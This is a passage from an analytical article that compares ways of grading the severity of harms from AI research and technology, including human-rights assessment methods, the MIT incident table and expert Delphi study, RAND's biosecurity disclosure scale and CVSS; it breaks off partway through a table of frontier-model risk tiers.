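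As a result, a low likelihood can offset the gravity of a harm. One hundred unlikely deaths score 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. A very likely minor harm to one hundred people also scores 5.5 (1 + 0.5 + 4), although the UN criteria would rank the deaths well above it. Leslie and colleagues partly guard against this by asking teams to check with experts and affected people whenever a harm judged unlikely still has a moderate or high index, to confirm that it is unlikely. The bands are also easy to misread. The proposal's explanation of them describes a serious, likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as high risk, but that harm scores 5.5, which is moderate.

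The questionnaire scores breadth by asking how many people the whole system would affect if the project grew as well as it could, and it uses that figure for each of the system's harms. A medical tool that served two million patients and killed one hundred would therefore get 2 points for breadth, rather than the 0.5 it would get if only the deaths were counted. The team reconsiders the figure for each harm later. A research paper has no list of customers, so a reviewer would have to guess who might use the method and then how many people those users would harm.

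Leslie and colleagues intended the index only for a first look. It helps a team decide how much care to take and whom to consult, and the highest index among all the harms sets the level of care for the project. In the full assessment that follows, the team and the people at risk discuss severity again, this time without letting likelihood decide the order. Reversibility gets its own rating only at this stage:

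- **Very low:** the harm may be permanent, as with death or long-term illness.
- **Low:** people can recover, but with serious difficulty and lasting effects, as with economic loss or worsening health.
- **Medium:** people can recover despite some difficulty, as with stress or extra costs.
- **High:** people can recover without any problem, as with the time it takes to correct a record.

Leslie and colleagues do not turn these ratings into points. Adding them to the index as points would count permanence twice, because the gravity levels already distinguish temporary, enduring and irreversible damage.

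### What the Council of Europe adopted

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is known as HUDERIA, after its focus on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024 as guidance that governments and companies may use, adapt or ignore. The methodology defines severity as a combination of scale, scope and reversibility, without points, bands or a formula, and treats probability as a separate variable.

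The adopted method gives reversibility more prominence by having the team consider it when first listing the possible harms. Under the Turing proposal, the team did not consider it separately until the full assessment, after calculating the index. The team is now less likely to overlook an irreversible harm to a few people in its initial review just because the harm has a low score.

In February 2026, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved supporting resources that include lists of risk factors, areas where AI may affect people's rights, and sectors that deserve attention. In the combined edition, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the scope of a harm includes how vulnerable the victims are and how long the effects last, as well as the number of victims. A harm to 500 refugees could therefore have a larger scope than the same harm to 500 people with more protection.

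Assessing severity without points leaves much more to the assessor's judgement. It removes the risk that a hundred deaths and a hundred annoyances will both score 5.5 and look equal. But two assessors who agree on every fact may still reach different results, with no rule to show that either is wrong.

### Applying the criteria to generative AI

The criteria work best when the assessor knows what a system does and who will use it. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) applied them to an entire industry, from the suppliers of training data to the people who use chatbots. BSR is a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its staff interviewed people from industry and civil society and drew on unpublished assessments of particular products.

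Breadth was the easiest criterion to estimate but the least useful for telling harms apart, because generative AI has so many users that BSR expected almost every harm to be very broad. BSR considered gravity and reversibility only at a high level because they varied too much with the situation for a firm answer. For example, a chatbot's mistake about a film is trivial, but the same kind of mistake about a medicine could kill someone.

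Likelihood was also less informative than it would have been for a single product. BSR thought it certain that bad actors would try to exploit generative AI, and noted that the technology had already produced many harmful outputs. But knowing that some misuse will happen doesn't help a reviewer decide whether forged intimate images or discriminatory hiring advice is more urgent.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), from the consultancy BSR, offers a more precise tool for narrower questions. It lists a "research project or publication decision" among the things an assessor might examine, so it comes closer than the other methods to reviewing a paper. It has five levels each for scope, scale, remediability and likelihood. The lowest level of likelihood is a 0–10% chance and the highest is 90–100%.

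BSR's table rates breadth by the share of a relevant population affected, not the number of victims. A fault that injured all 50 patients of a small clinic would get the highest level, while a leak affecting two million of a service's 200 million users would get the lowest. BSR expects assessors to adapt the table and suggests they might use numerical ranges instead. If they keep using shares, the rating depends heavily on which population they choose. The same leak would get the highest level if they counted only users whose records were in the stolen file.

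The levels for gravity overlap. BSR reserves the highest for irreversible effects on someone's physical, mental, civic or material well-being, and the lowest for effects that are indirect or minimal. A thief who takes $20 and never returns it has done minimal damage that is also irreversible. Most assessors would choose the lowest level, but the wording allows either. Reversibility also has its own row in the table, so permanence counts twice here too.

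BSR also asks assessors to consider how harms build up over time. One AI-generated sexist image may do little damage, but a steady supply could contribute to violence against women. A reviewer who graded each image separately would miss this. Whether many small harms can add up to a severe one is both a moral and a practical question.

### When too many harms are severe

Many harms can qualify as severe because one characteristic is enough. Any widely used method meets the test for breadth, and any leak of private information may meet the test for reversibility, because people who learn someone's diagnosis cannot be made to forget it. Leslie and colleagues' catastrophic level gives the same 4 points to a death, an unlawful detention and damage to democracy, and their worst-case rule moves doubtful cases up the scale. A committee that applied these criteria to a hundred AI papers might well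 put most of them in the top class and learn little about which ones deserved its attention.

Defenders of the approach reply that it is meant to decide which harms to deal with first, not to total the losses. *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Business Activities*, an academic article on good practice, lists addressing impacts according to severity as one of its five criteria for such assessments. A company that follows the United Nations guide deals with its most severe harms first, but remains responsible for every harm on the list until it has dealt with them all. Low-ranked harms have to wait, but the company may not ignore them, which is an advantage over a threshold for mass death.

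The reply also explains why breadth counts for so little in the index. If the aim is to protect each person, a death should not be outranked by minor inconveniences, however many people they affect. Under Leslie and colleagues' points, it never is on severity alone. A minor harm to more than a million people scores 3 and a serious one scores 4, both below the 4.5 for a single death. Only a critical harm can reach 4.5, and it must affect more than 100,000 people to do so.

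The reply is less convincing when two grave harms compete. The index treats one death and ten thousand deaths alike, though a sensible order would put the ten thousand first. The UN criteria allow an assessor to solve this by comparing numbers within the top class. An assessor can also break a tie under Principle 24 by asking which harm a delay would make harder to repair. If criminals have just obtained a list of dissidents' addresses, warning the dissidents today may save them, so that should come before compensating people who have already lost their savings and will be no worse off next week.

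An order of priority can help a laboratory with twenty papers decide which to send to outside experts first, or help an author decide which part of a paper to make safer first. However, it cannot show whether the worst remaining harm is bad enough to stop publication, because some harm will always rank first, even if all of them are minor.

The author also can't simply weigh that harm against the paper's benefits. BSR interprets the UN principles to mean that a company may not use a product's benefits as an excuse for failing to address its risks. BSR recommends protecting both sets of rights as fully as possible and restricting one only where no milder measure would work. For the hospital records, the author might publish the weakness and a way to fix it but withhold the program that matches names to patients.

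The order also depends on a company being able to return to the lesser harms later. A company that runs a chatbot can do this by fixing its worst fault first and the others over the following months. Because a published method cannot be taken back, an author needs to consider the whole list before the paper comes out.

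## The case for one table covering every kind of harm

A reviewer with time to study only one of two papers may have to choose between a method for stealing money and a method for exposing medical records. Either choice implies that one harm is worse, or at least more urgent. People who favour a single table for all harms argue that reviewers, companies and governments make such comparisons whenever they set priorities, so they should write them down. If the table gives privacy too little weight, critics can then point to the level they would change, which they can't do if the judgement is never written down.

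A table also covers harms, such as discrimination, that fall far below a threshold of thousands of deaths. Because its levels have fixed definitions, "severe" would mean the same thing in two laboratories, which the UN criteria don't guarantee.

The hard part of using one table is making the levels match across kinds of harm. Anyone who puts a privacy breach and a number of deaths at the same level has to show that they are equally bad.

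### From a list of harms to five levels

The best-known table of this kind grew out of a framework that had no levels. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted people who collect reports of AI harm to record them in the same way. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, showed steep rises in harmful incidents, but their totals differed widely, probably because their editors defined harm differently.

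Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, drew on a year of work classifying about 100 incidents. They separated tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Tangible harm includes death, injury and financial loss, while intangible harm includes psychological harm and violations of privacy or democratic norms. They also required a clear chain of events from the AI system to the harm, and distinguished harm that happened from harm that could have happened.

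One incident can involve several kinds of harm. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many lost their payments and fell into debt, which is a tangible harm. The system also accused immigrant families disproportionately, which is an intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase's framework records both, but it can't show which was worse because they left severity and spread to a future version.

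Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied the levels. He needed them for a program that uses a language model to grade reports in the AI Incident Database, which were becoming too numerous to grade by hand. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the program's two stages. The model first summarises an incident and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had caused it to make mistakes. Mylius rated ten kinds of harm taken from CSET's work, but wrote, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories." He claimed only that a higher level was worse within the same category, so a level 4 for privacy was worse than a level 3 for privacy.

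The program now feeds MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which has 13 categories with five levels each. The three new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker covers more than 1,400 incidents and grades them one at a time, so it leaves out diffuse harms such as job losses spread over many employers.

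The next table shows four of the ten original categories, in the wording that the research group MIT FutureTech gave experts in a 2025 survey.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
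| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of democratic institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
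| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Each level covers a wide range of harm. In the earlier example of two voice-cloning frauds, one took $50 million and the other $5 million, and both count as substantial. The police returned the larger sum, but that doesn't affect its rating because the financial column doesn't measure reversibility. Of the ten columns, only the one for environmental damage uses the words "reversible" and "irreversible", and only at three of its five levels.

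The size of the steps also varies between columns. From level 2 upwards, each financial level covers a hundredfold range, while the severe level for physical harm covers a ten-thousandfold range, from about a hundred casualties to a million. Below that level, the wording oddly classes severe injuries as minor harm if nobody dies, however many people are hurt. Read literally, the table would give a faulty medical device that blinded 10,000 people the same level as one that blinded a single person. Someone who judges severity by what happens to each victim would find that hard to accept.

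When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied. This rule avoids the dubious arithmetic of adding level numbers. It also gives a harm that is substantial in all ten columns the same grade as one substantial in a single column.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the table to compare 24 risks from AI. They chose the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own if they wish. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings without pressuring anyone to agree with a famous colleague.

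*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports three rounds of expert ratings collected between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The ratings covered 24 risks drawn from an MIT collection that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

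For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was by 2030. They did this once for a future in which companies and governments carry on as they are ("business as usual"), and once for a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards ("pragmatic mitigations"). Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The mean severity is then

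0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
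| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races that push developers to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate propaganda has its own category.

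The five kinds of harm have similar mean severity scores but differ more in their estimated chance of catastrophe. On average, the experts rated weapons and cyberattacks only 0.05 points more severe than false information on the five-point scale, but gave them a 21.0% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. The intervals for these two percentages overlap, so a different panel might have given closer estimates.

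A mean severity score can hide the chance of catastrophe. If one risk is certain to cause substantial harm and another is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm, both have a mean severity of 3. But if the harm is financial, the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The mean treats the levels as evenly spaced, although each level represents at least a hundred times as much money as the one below. Saeri and colleagues were right to report the chance of catastrophe separately, and it deserves more attention than the mean.

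Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Safeguards lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53, but the chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five.

In these estimates, a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, so a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even in a future where society was flourishing.

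The risks also can't simply be added together. The researchers warned that the risks are not independent and that their categories overlap, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18) if they were independent. As an example of overlap, if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

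### Fraud and privacy

Many published AI methods could contribute to fraud or loss of privacy, so both harms matter to anyone reviewing AI research. The study had 93 experts on fraud and 106 on privacy. Neither risk was among the top five by mean severity, so neither scored above 3.44, the mean for false information. Each still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, with or without safeguards.

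The experts' written comments, which Saeri and colleagues published in a supplement, help explain the ratings. One expert on fraud wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. The table has no such threshold, but $20 billion a year for five years makes $100 billion, so this expert had evidently added up all the scams in the period. Another expert put the chance of severe harm at 5%, imagining a single event in which a criminal uses AI to trick someone with access to a hospital, power grid or water system, and the disruption injures people. Both experts answered the same question with the same table, but the first rated the combined harm from thousands of thefts and the second rated one attack.

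An expert predicted frequent privacy leaks at the substantial level and occasional severe ones, such as the exposure of a whole nation's health or financial records. The expert thought catastrophic harm was possible but rare, because somebody would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it over a long period. Better habits, such as deleting data sooner and not storing what users type, would make the worst outcomes less likely, but substantial leaks would stay common because more people would be using the systems.

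This reasoning follows the wording of the privacy column closely. A leak is severe whether it affects two million people or 200 million. To reach the top level, a privacy harm has to amount to a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. In the financial column, ordinary thefts reach the top level if there are enough of them. Fraud may therefore be graded catastrophic more easily than privacy harms, for reasons unrelated to how much the victims suffer.

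The fraud category also included blackmail and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. The experts' table had no column for psychological harm, though MIT's tracker now has one. An expert grading the harm to a teenager whose classmates had circulated a faked nude picture of them would have had to call it a breach of privacy, a violation of rights or harmful content, and none of those columns covers the psychological harm to the teenager.

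### Doubts about the anchors

Saeri and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of their table. They asked how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and did not claim to know. They needed a table to estimate such different harms, and used the best one they could find.

They worried most that the anchors on one level might not be equally bad. "Authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, sits on the same level as a million deaths, but they suggested that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths. If so, the table understates the danger from power centralization, because an expert has no higher level to choose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as equally severe, while the table puts those deaths one level below that much damage.

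Whether a risk counts as catastrophic can depend on a single threshold in the financial anchor. In an early version, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud objected that this was too low compared with the other anchors. Some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year, so they would have counted as catastrophic before AI made anything worse. Saeri and colleagues raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore has no level, and one participant asked which box to use. The researchers had considered adding a sixth level, but thought it would burden the experts without making the answers much more precise.

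The episode supports both sides. Because the figure was written down, six people could see that it was wrong and have it changed. But nobody could test the anchor for democratic collapse in the same way, because there is no running total to compare it with. The numerical columns are easier to correct, and probably easier to use. Saeri and colleagues suspected that some experts had concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to count, and that the levels were easier to picture for attacks than for slow social change.

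A table can also fail by leaving something out. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, in case they can suffer. No column covered it, so the researchers told experts to adapt the one for human rights. Many found this difficult, and the risk got low ratings. Saeri and colleagues removed it from their main figures and warned readers not to conclude from the ratings that the risk was unimportant.

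Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale with overreliance on AI. It ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts, including those from other fields, chose the three risks that concerned them most. People outside a field may worry about whatever is in the news, or they may care about losses the table leaves out, such as weaker friendships or poorer judgement.

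### How far graders agree

The experts broadly agreed that most of the risks would cause roughly substantial harm. They differed most over the worst outcomes, especially how many of their 100 points to put on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no track record, such as power centralization, than about risks like cybercrime, where past losses give experts a basis for their estimates. The risks with no track record were also among those with the highest estimated chances of catastrophe, so the figures that matter most for setting priorities are among the least settled.

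The average may be too high as well. Some of the experts volunteered for the study, and all the experts rated the subjects they worked on, which they may fear more than other people do. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe. They add that small changes to the anchors could move a risk from one side of 10% to the other.

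Grading past incidents should be easier, since the harm has already happened. Mylius spot-checked the program's ratings and found that about 20% of incidents might differ by one or two levels from a human's rating. Differences were more common in categories that depend on a report's wording than in those that depend on numbers. In the financial column, an error of one level can mean rating a $5 million loss as if it were a $500 million loss.

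The program has improved since then. MIT reports that it now agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article on the subject. This comparison doesn't show how often two experts agree, and they may disagree often. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the AI Incident Database's curators often give the same incident different severity ratings because the reports are incomplete. A reviewer grading an unpublished paper has no incident report and must imagine the incident.

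Agreement of this sort would not settle the worry about anchors, because two graders can agree that a leak is level 4 for privacy and a theft is level 3 for money without either believing that the leak is worse.

### Ranking harms without amounts

Vei and colleagues think that precise scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and propose using only the order of the scores. They argue that people can agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. Their measure, AIH, turns a set of ranks into one number for each kind of harm. A high number is supposed to mean that the harm falls mostly in the worst levels and deserves attention first.

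To calculate it, an analyst puts the severity levels in order and finds the share of incidents at each one. The analyst then draws a line that starts at zero and moves right by the share of incidents at each level, while rising by an equal step each time. AIH is the area under the line. With *M* levels, and a share *f*ₖ of the incidents at level *k*, the area is

AIH = Σ *f*ₖ × (2*k* − 1) / 2*M*

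With five levels, an incident therefore counts for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on its level. Here are three kinds of harm with ten invented incidents each.

| Level | Weight | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Substantial | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
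| **AIH** | | **0.30** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Financial loss scores (4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.30 and ranks last, as most people would expect. But privacy and democratic norms tie, even though half of the incidents affecting democratic norms were catastrophes and no privacy breach was worse than substantial.

The tie occurs because AIH is the average rank minus a half, divided by the number of levels. Relabelling the top level 10 instead of 5 would change nothing, since the method uses only the order of the levels. But to take an average, it has to assign them numbers, and it spaces those evenly. Mean severity in the Delphi study also assumes evenly spaced levels. If we put that study's results through the formula, weapons and cyberattacks would score about 0.60 and false information about 0.59, and all 24 risks would stay in the same order.

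AIH also doesn't account for the number of incidents. Ten thefts and ten thousand thefts get the same score if the same proportion falls on each level, so the measure can't show which kind of harm does more damage in total.

Vei and colleagues tested the method on 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. The annotations recorded who suffered the harm but not how badly, so the researchers ranked nine groups of victims. Their ranking, offered only as an illustration, put artists and content creators lowest and the general public highest. Political and economic harms scored 0.85, physical harms 0.73, and financial and business harms 0.51. Political and economic harms scored highest largely because they tend to affect the public and governments, the two highest-ranked groups.

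The ranking of harms stayed almost the same when the researchers swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the highest and lowest categories kept their places even after the researchers deleted 80% of the annotations at random. The ranking was much less stable when they allowed any ordering of the groups. Political and economic harms could then score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, and financial harms from 0.35 to 0.67. The method is therefore dependable only for people who already roughly agree about whose suffering matters most.

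Vei and colleagues also explain how to apply AIH to MIT's tracker by using the severity ratings in place of the groups. An analyst who then ranked privacy against financial loss would be assuming that a level 4 means the same in both columns, which Mylius declined to assert. With ranks, the analyst doesn't have to say how much worse one level is than the next within a column, but ranks don't make levels comparable across columns.

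To line up the levels for different kinds of harm, someone would have to ask people directly whether, say, the collapse of one country's democracy is worse than the theft of $10 billion, and keep adjusting the anchors until the answers matched the levels. Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study for this. It might produce a better table, or show that experts disagree about these comparisons as much as they do about the chance of catastrophe.

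## The case for a separate scale for each kind of harm

Mylius wrote the MIT table's original levels to compare privacy breaches with other privacy breaches, and thefts with other thefts. People who favour separate scales think graders should only compare harms of the same kind. They argue that each field already has its own unit of harm, records and experts, and that a shared score such as "Level 4" doesn't show what a reviewer most needs to know, such as whether a paper calls for a vaccine specialist or a software patch.

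A scale designed for one field can also include criteria that would make no sense in others. For example, biologists need to know whether a mutation would let a virus infect a new species, and security engineers whether an attacker must first log in.

### Biology and the decision to publish

RAND, an American research organisation, has built a biological scale for deciding whether to publish. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. The procedure covers information hazards, meaning true findings that could help someone do harm, and includes findings from AI work in biology. One example it gives is that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications. His group used journal articles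 to set up a basic laboratory but never carried out an anthrax attack.

The researcher leading a project first fills in a form that usually takes less than half an hour. If the project goes ahead, the researcher completes a longer form within eight weeks, then repeats both before publication. The longer form supplies the scores:

1. The researcher scores four questions about likelihood and four about consequences from 1 to 5.
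2. The researcher averages each set of four.
3. The researcher converts the averages into two "anchored" scores that fit a five-by-five matrix.
4. The cell where the two scores meet gives the project's risk group.
5. The risk group points to a recommended action.

The five likelihood levels run from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". Atanda and colleagues made them by merging the seven probability bands of a US intelligence standard. The impact scale runs from "negligible impact" to "catastrophic impact".

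| Risk group | Risk from disclosure | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Do the research and publish without restriction |
| Intermediate | Some | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Major | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not do the research |

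For example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 falls in the intermediate group. The center would publish the results but leave out the methods and sensitive data. The risk group is the main consideration, but the center's leaders also weigh the benefits of the work and can ask a panel of experts for advice on a new or severe hazard.

The consequence questions are in the part of the form about managing misuse, along with questions such as whether anyone could detect it early or trace who was responsible. The impact score therefore depends on how well society could respond as well as on what the finding could do. Biosecurity experts are well placed to judge society's ability to respond, which a death toll alone would not show. As in the Delphi study, though, an average can hide the worst outcomes. Scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four scores of 2.

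The matrix also works badly for unlikely disasters. Atanda and colleagues point out that the lowest likelihood band may include chances as different as 0.01% and 1%. If a finding could lead to a million deaths, those chances mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths, yet both get the same score. For such cases they suggest calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with that of other unlikely but grave events.

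### The consequence test in American policy

American policy on dangerous biological research has moved from listing specific agents and toxins to considering the harm that research could cause. The 2012 version applied to 15 agents and toxins with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic devastation, according to Aftergood's *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (2012). The 2024 version covered research whose results someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

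In May 2025, a White House executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties. New restrictions were due within months, but the magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a policy.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that produce, or have a substantial risk of producing, one of seven results, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment. The ban applies only if the experiment could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

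The policy defines these as substantial harm to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. Its public health example is "a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the function of the health system", so an outbreak might meet the definition in a country with few hospital beds but not in one with many. Effects on several areas, such as farming, energy and tourism, can also count together. Even a rule written for one field therefore combines different kinds of harm, though it lets reviewers decide how much weight to give each.

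The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including designing new microbes with software, unless it involves countries or institutions the government considers a concern. It applies once someone proposes to make the microbe. An AI paper containing a dangerous design could therefore fall outside the funding ban, although the policy's definition of consequences mentions information hazards. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous experiments, but ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, wrote in its summary that the government did not intend to impede publication.

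The 2025 suspension remains in force until federal agencies issue their own guidance and set up the new review system. The guidance is due by mid-January 2027.

### Software flaws

Many companies grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the non-profit FIRST. In version 4.0, an analyst rates 11 features of a flaw. Five concern how easily someone could exploit it, for example whether the attacker needs an account or has to trick a user. The other six concern damage to confidentiality (attackers can't read private data), integrity (they can't change it) and availability (the system keeps working). According to the security company Sophos, the analyst rates each kind of damage as high, low or none, once for the flawed system and once for other systems that the attack reaches.

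FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification combines these ratings into a score from 0 to 10, using worst-case assumptions about the threat and the place where the software runs. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10 as critical.

The score describes the features of a flaw that stay the same wherever it occurs, so it does not count victims. A faulty program might run on one test computer or in ten thousand hospitals, and the analyst often can't know which. A flaw that lets an intruder read everything on a server gets the same basic score whether the server stores lunch menus or medical records. FIRST calls this score "severity" but warns users not to treat it as a measure of risk, and advises them to consider financial losses and possible injuries as well.

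A hospital can adjust the score for its own circumstances, and version 4.0 lets it account for danger to people's safety. SecurityWeek reported that the new version also has optional labels for whether attackers could automate an attack and how well a system would recover. These labels come closest to breadth and reversibility, but they don't change the score.

A specialist scale should at least give similar answers when different specialists use it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 users of CVSS version 3.1. One question was whether an attack would affect anything beyond the flawed component. For each of the five flaws used to test this question, about 60% said no and 40% said yes, which was barely better than no agreement.

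Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Years of experience made no difference to how closely people followed the official guidance. Those who knew more of its details followed it more closely, but 30% of all participants had never read it. Still, 80% found CVSS useful.

CVSS 4.0 dropped the question about other components and has analysts rate the damage to each system separately. Some evidence suggests that raters agree more when using the new version. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated 25 threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments, using the 11 features from CVSS 4.0 and ten additional factors. The researchers then calculated the scores, and two raters' scores for a threat fell in the same severity band 92% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which could be common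 if most of the threats belonged in one band, and the additional factors mean the study did not test CVSS alone.

Organisations also rate the same flaws differently. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the NVD's version 3.1 ratings with those of 266 other organisations that rated the same flaws. For 194 of these organisations, the rating of the median flaw differed from the NVD's on at least one of eight features. Microsoft gave different ratings to flaws that it described in identical words. Zhang and colleagues found that consistency had improved since 2025, and that some of the differences were justified.

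Specialists also don't always agree on what to measure. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for deciding which software flaws to fix first, and found that its ratings matched theirs no better than chance. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Some disagreement is expected, because one of the systems predicts whether attackers will use a flaw, while CVSS describes what the flaw would let them do. But a reviewer who wants a single scale for software harms still has to choose between them.

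### Money lost and records exposed

Fraud is usually measured by the money lost. Investigators can often get the amount from bank records, and a bank can compare it with the cost of prevention. But a $5,000 loss may be a nuisance to one victim and several months' rent to another. The figure also leaves out fear and shame, which may be the worst part of blackmail, and any theft that the victim never notices or is too embarrassed to report.

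For privacy, the usual unit is the number of records exposed. A grader can give a diagnosis more weight than a phone number because it is more sensitive. If a phone number counts as 1 and a diagnosis as 10, a leak of 50 million phone numbers scores 50 million and a leak of two million diagnoses scores 20 million. If a diagnosis counts as 30 instead, the second leak scores 60 million and becomes the worse one. Even a scale for privacy alone therefore requires judgements about how to weigh one kind of record against another, but people who work with medical data are better placed to make them than a general committee.

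A count of records also doesn't measure what people do with them. The home address that puts a dissident in danger counts as only one record, probably with a low weight. An AI method might do harm without exposing any new records. If it can infer from an ordinary shopping list that someone is pregnant, the inference itself violates that person's privacy, and old leaks that once seemed harmless become more dangerous.

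### Grading the model and listing the harms

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has one set of three tiers for cyberattacks and another for weapons. It defines the weapons tiers mainly for chemical and biological threats.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public sources, or practical help with known methods | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help |
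| 2 | Lets small groups automate attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Helps people with basic training create known threats |
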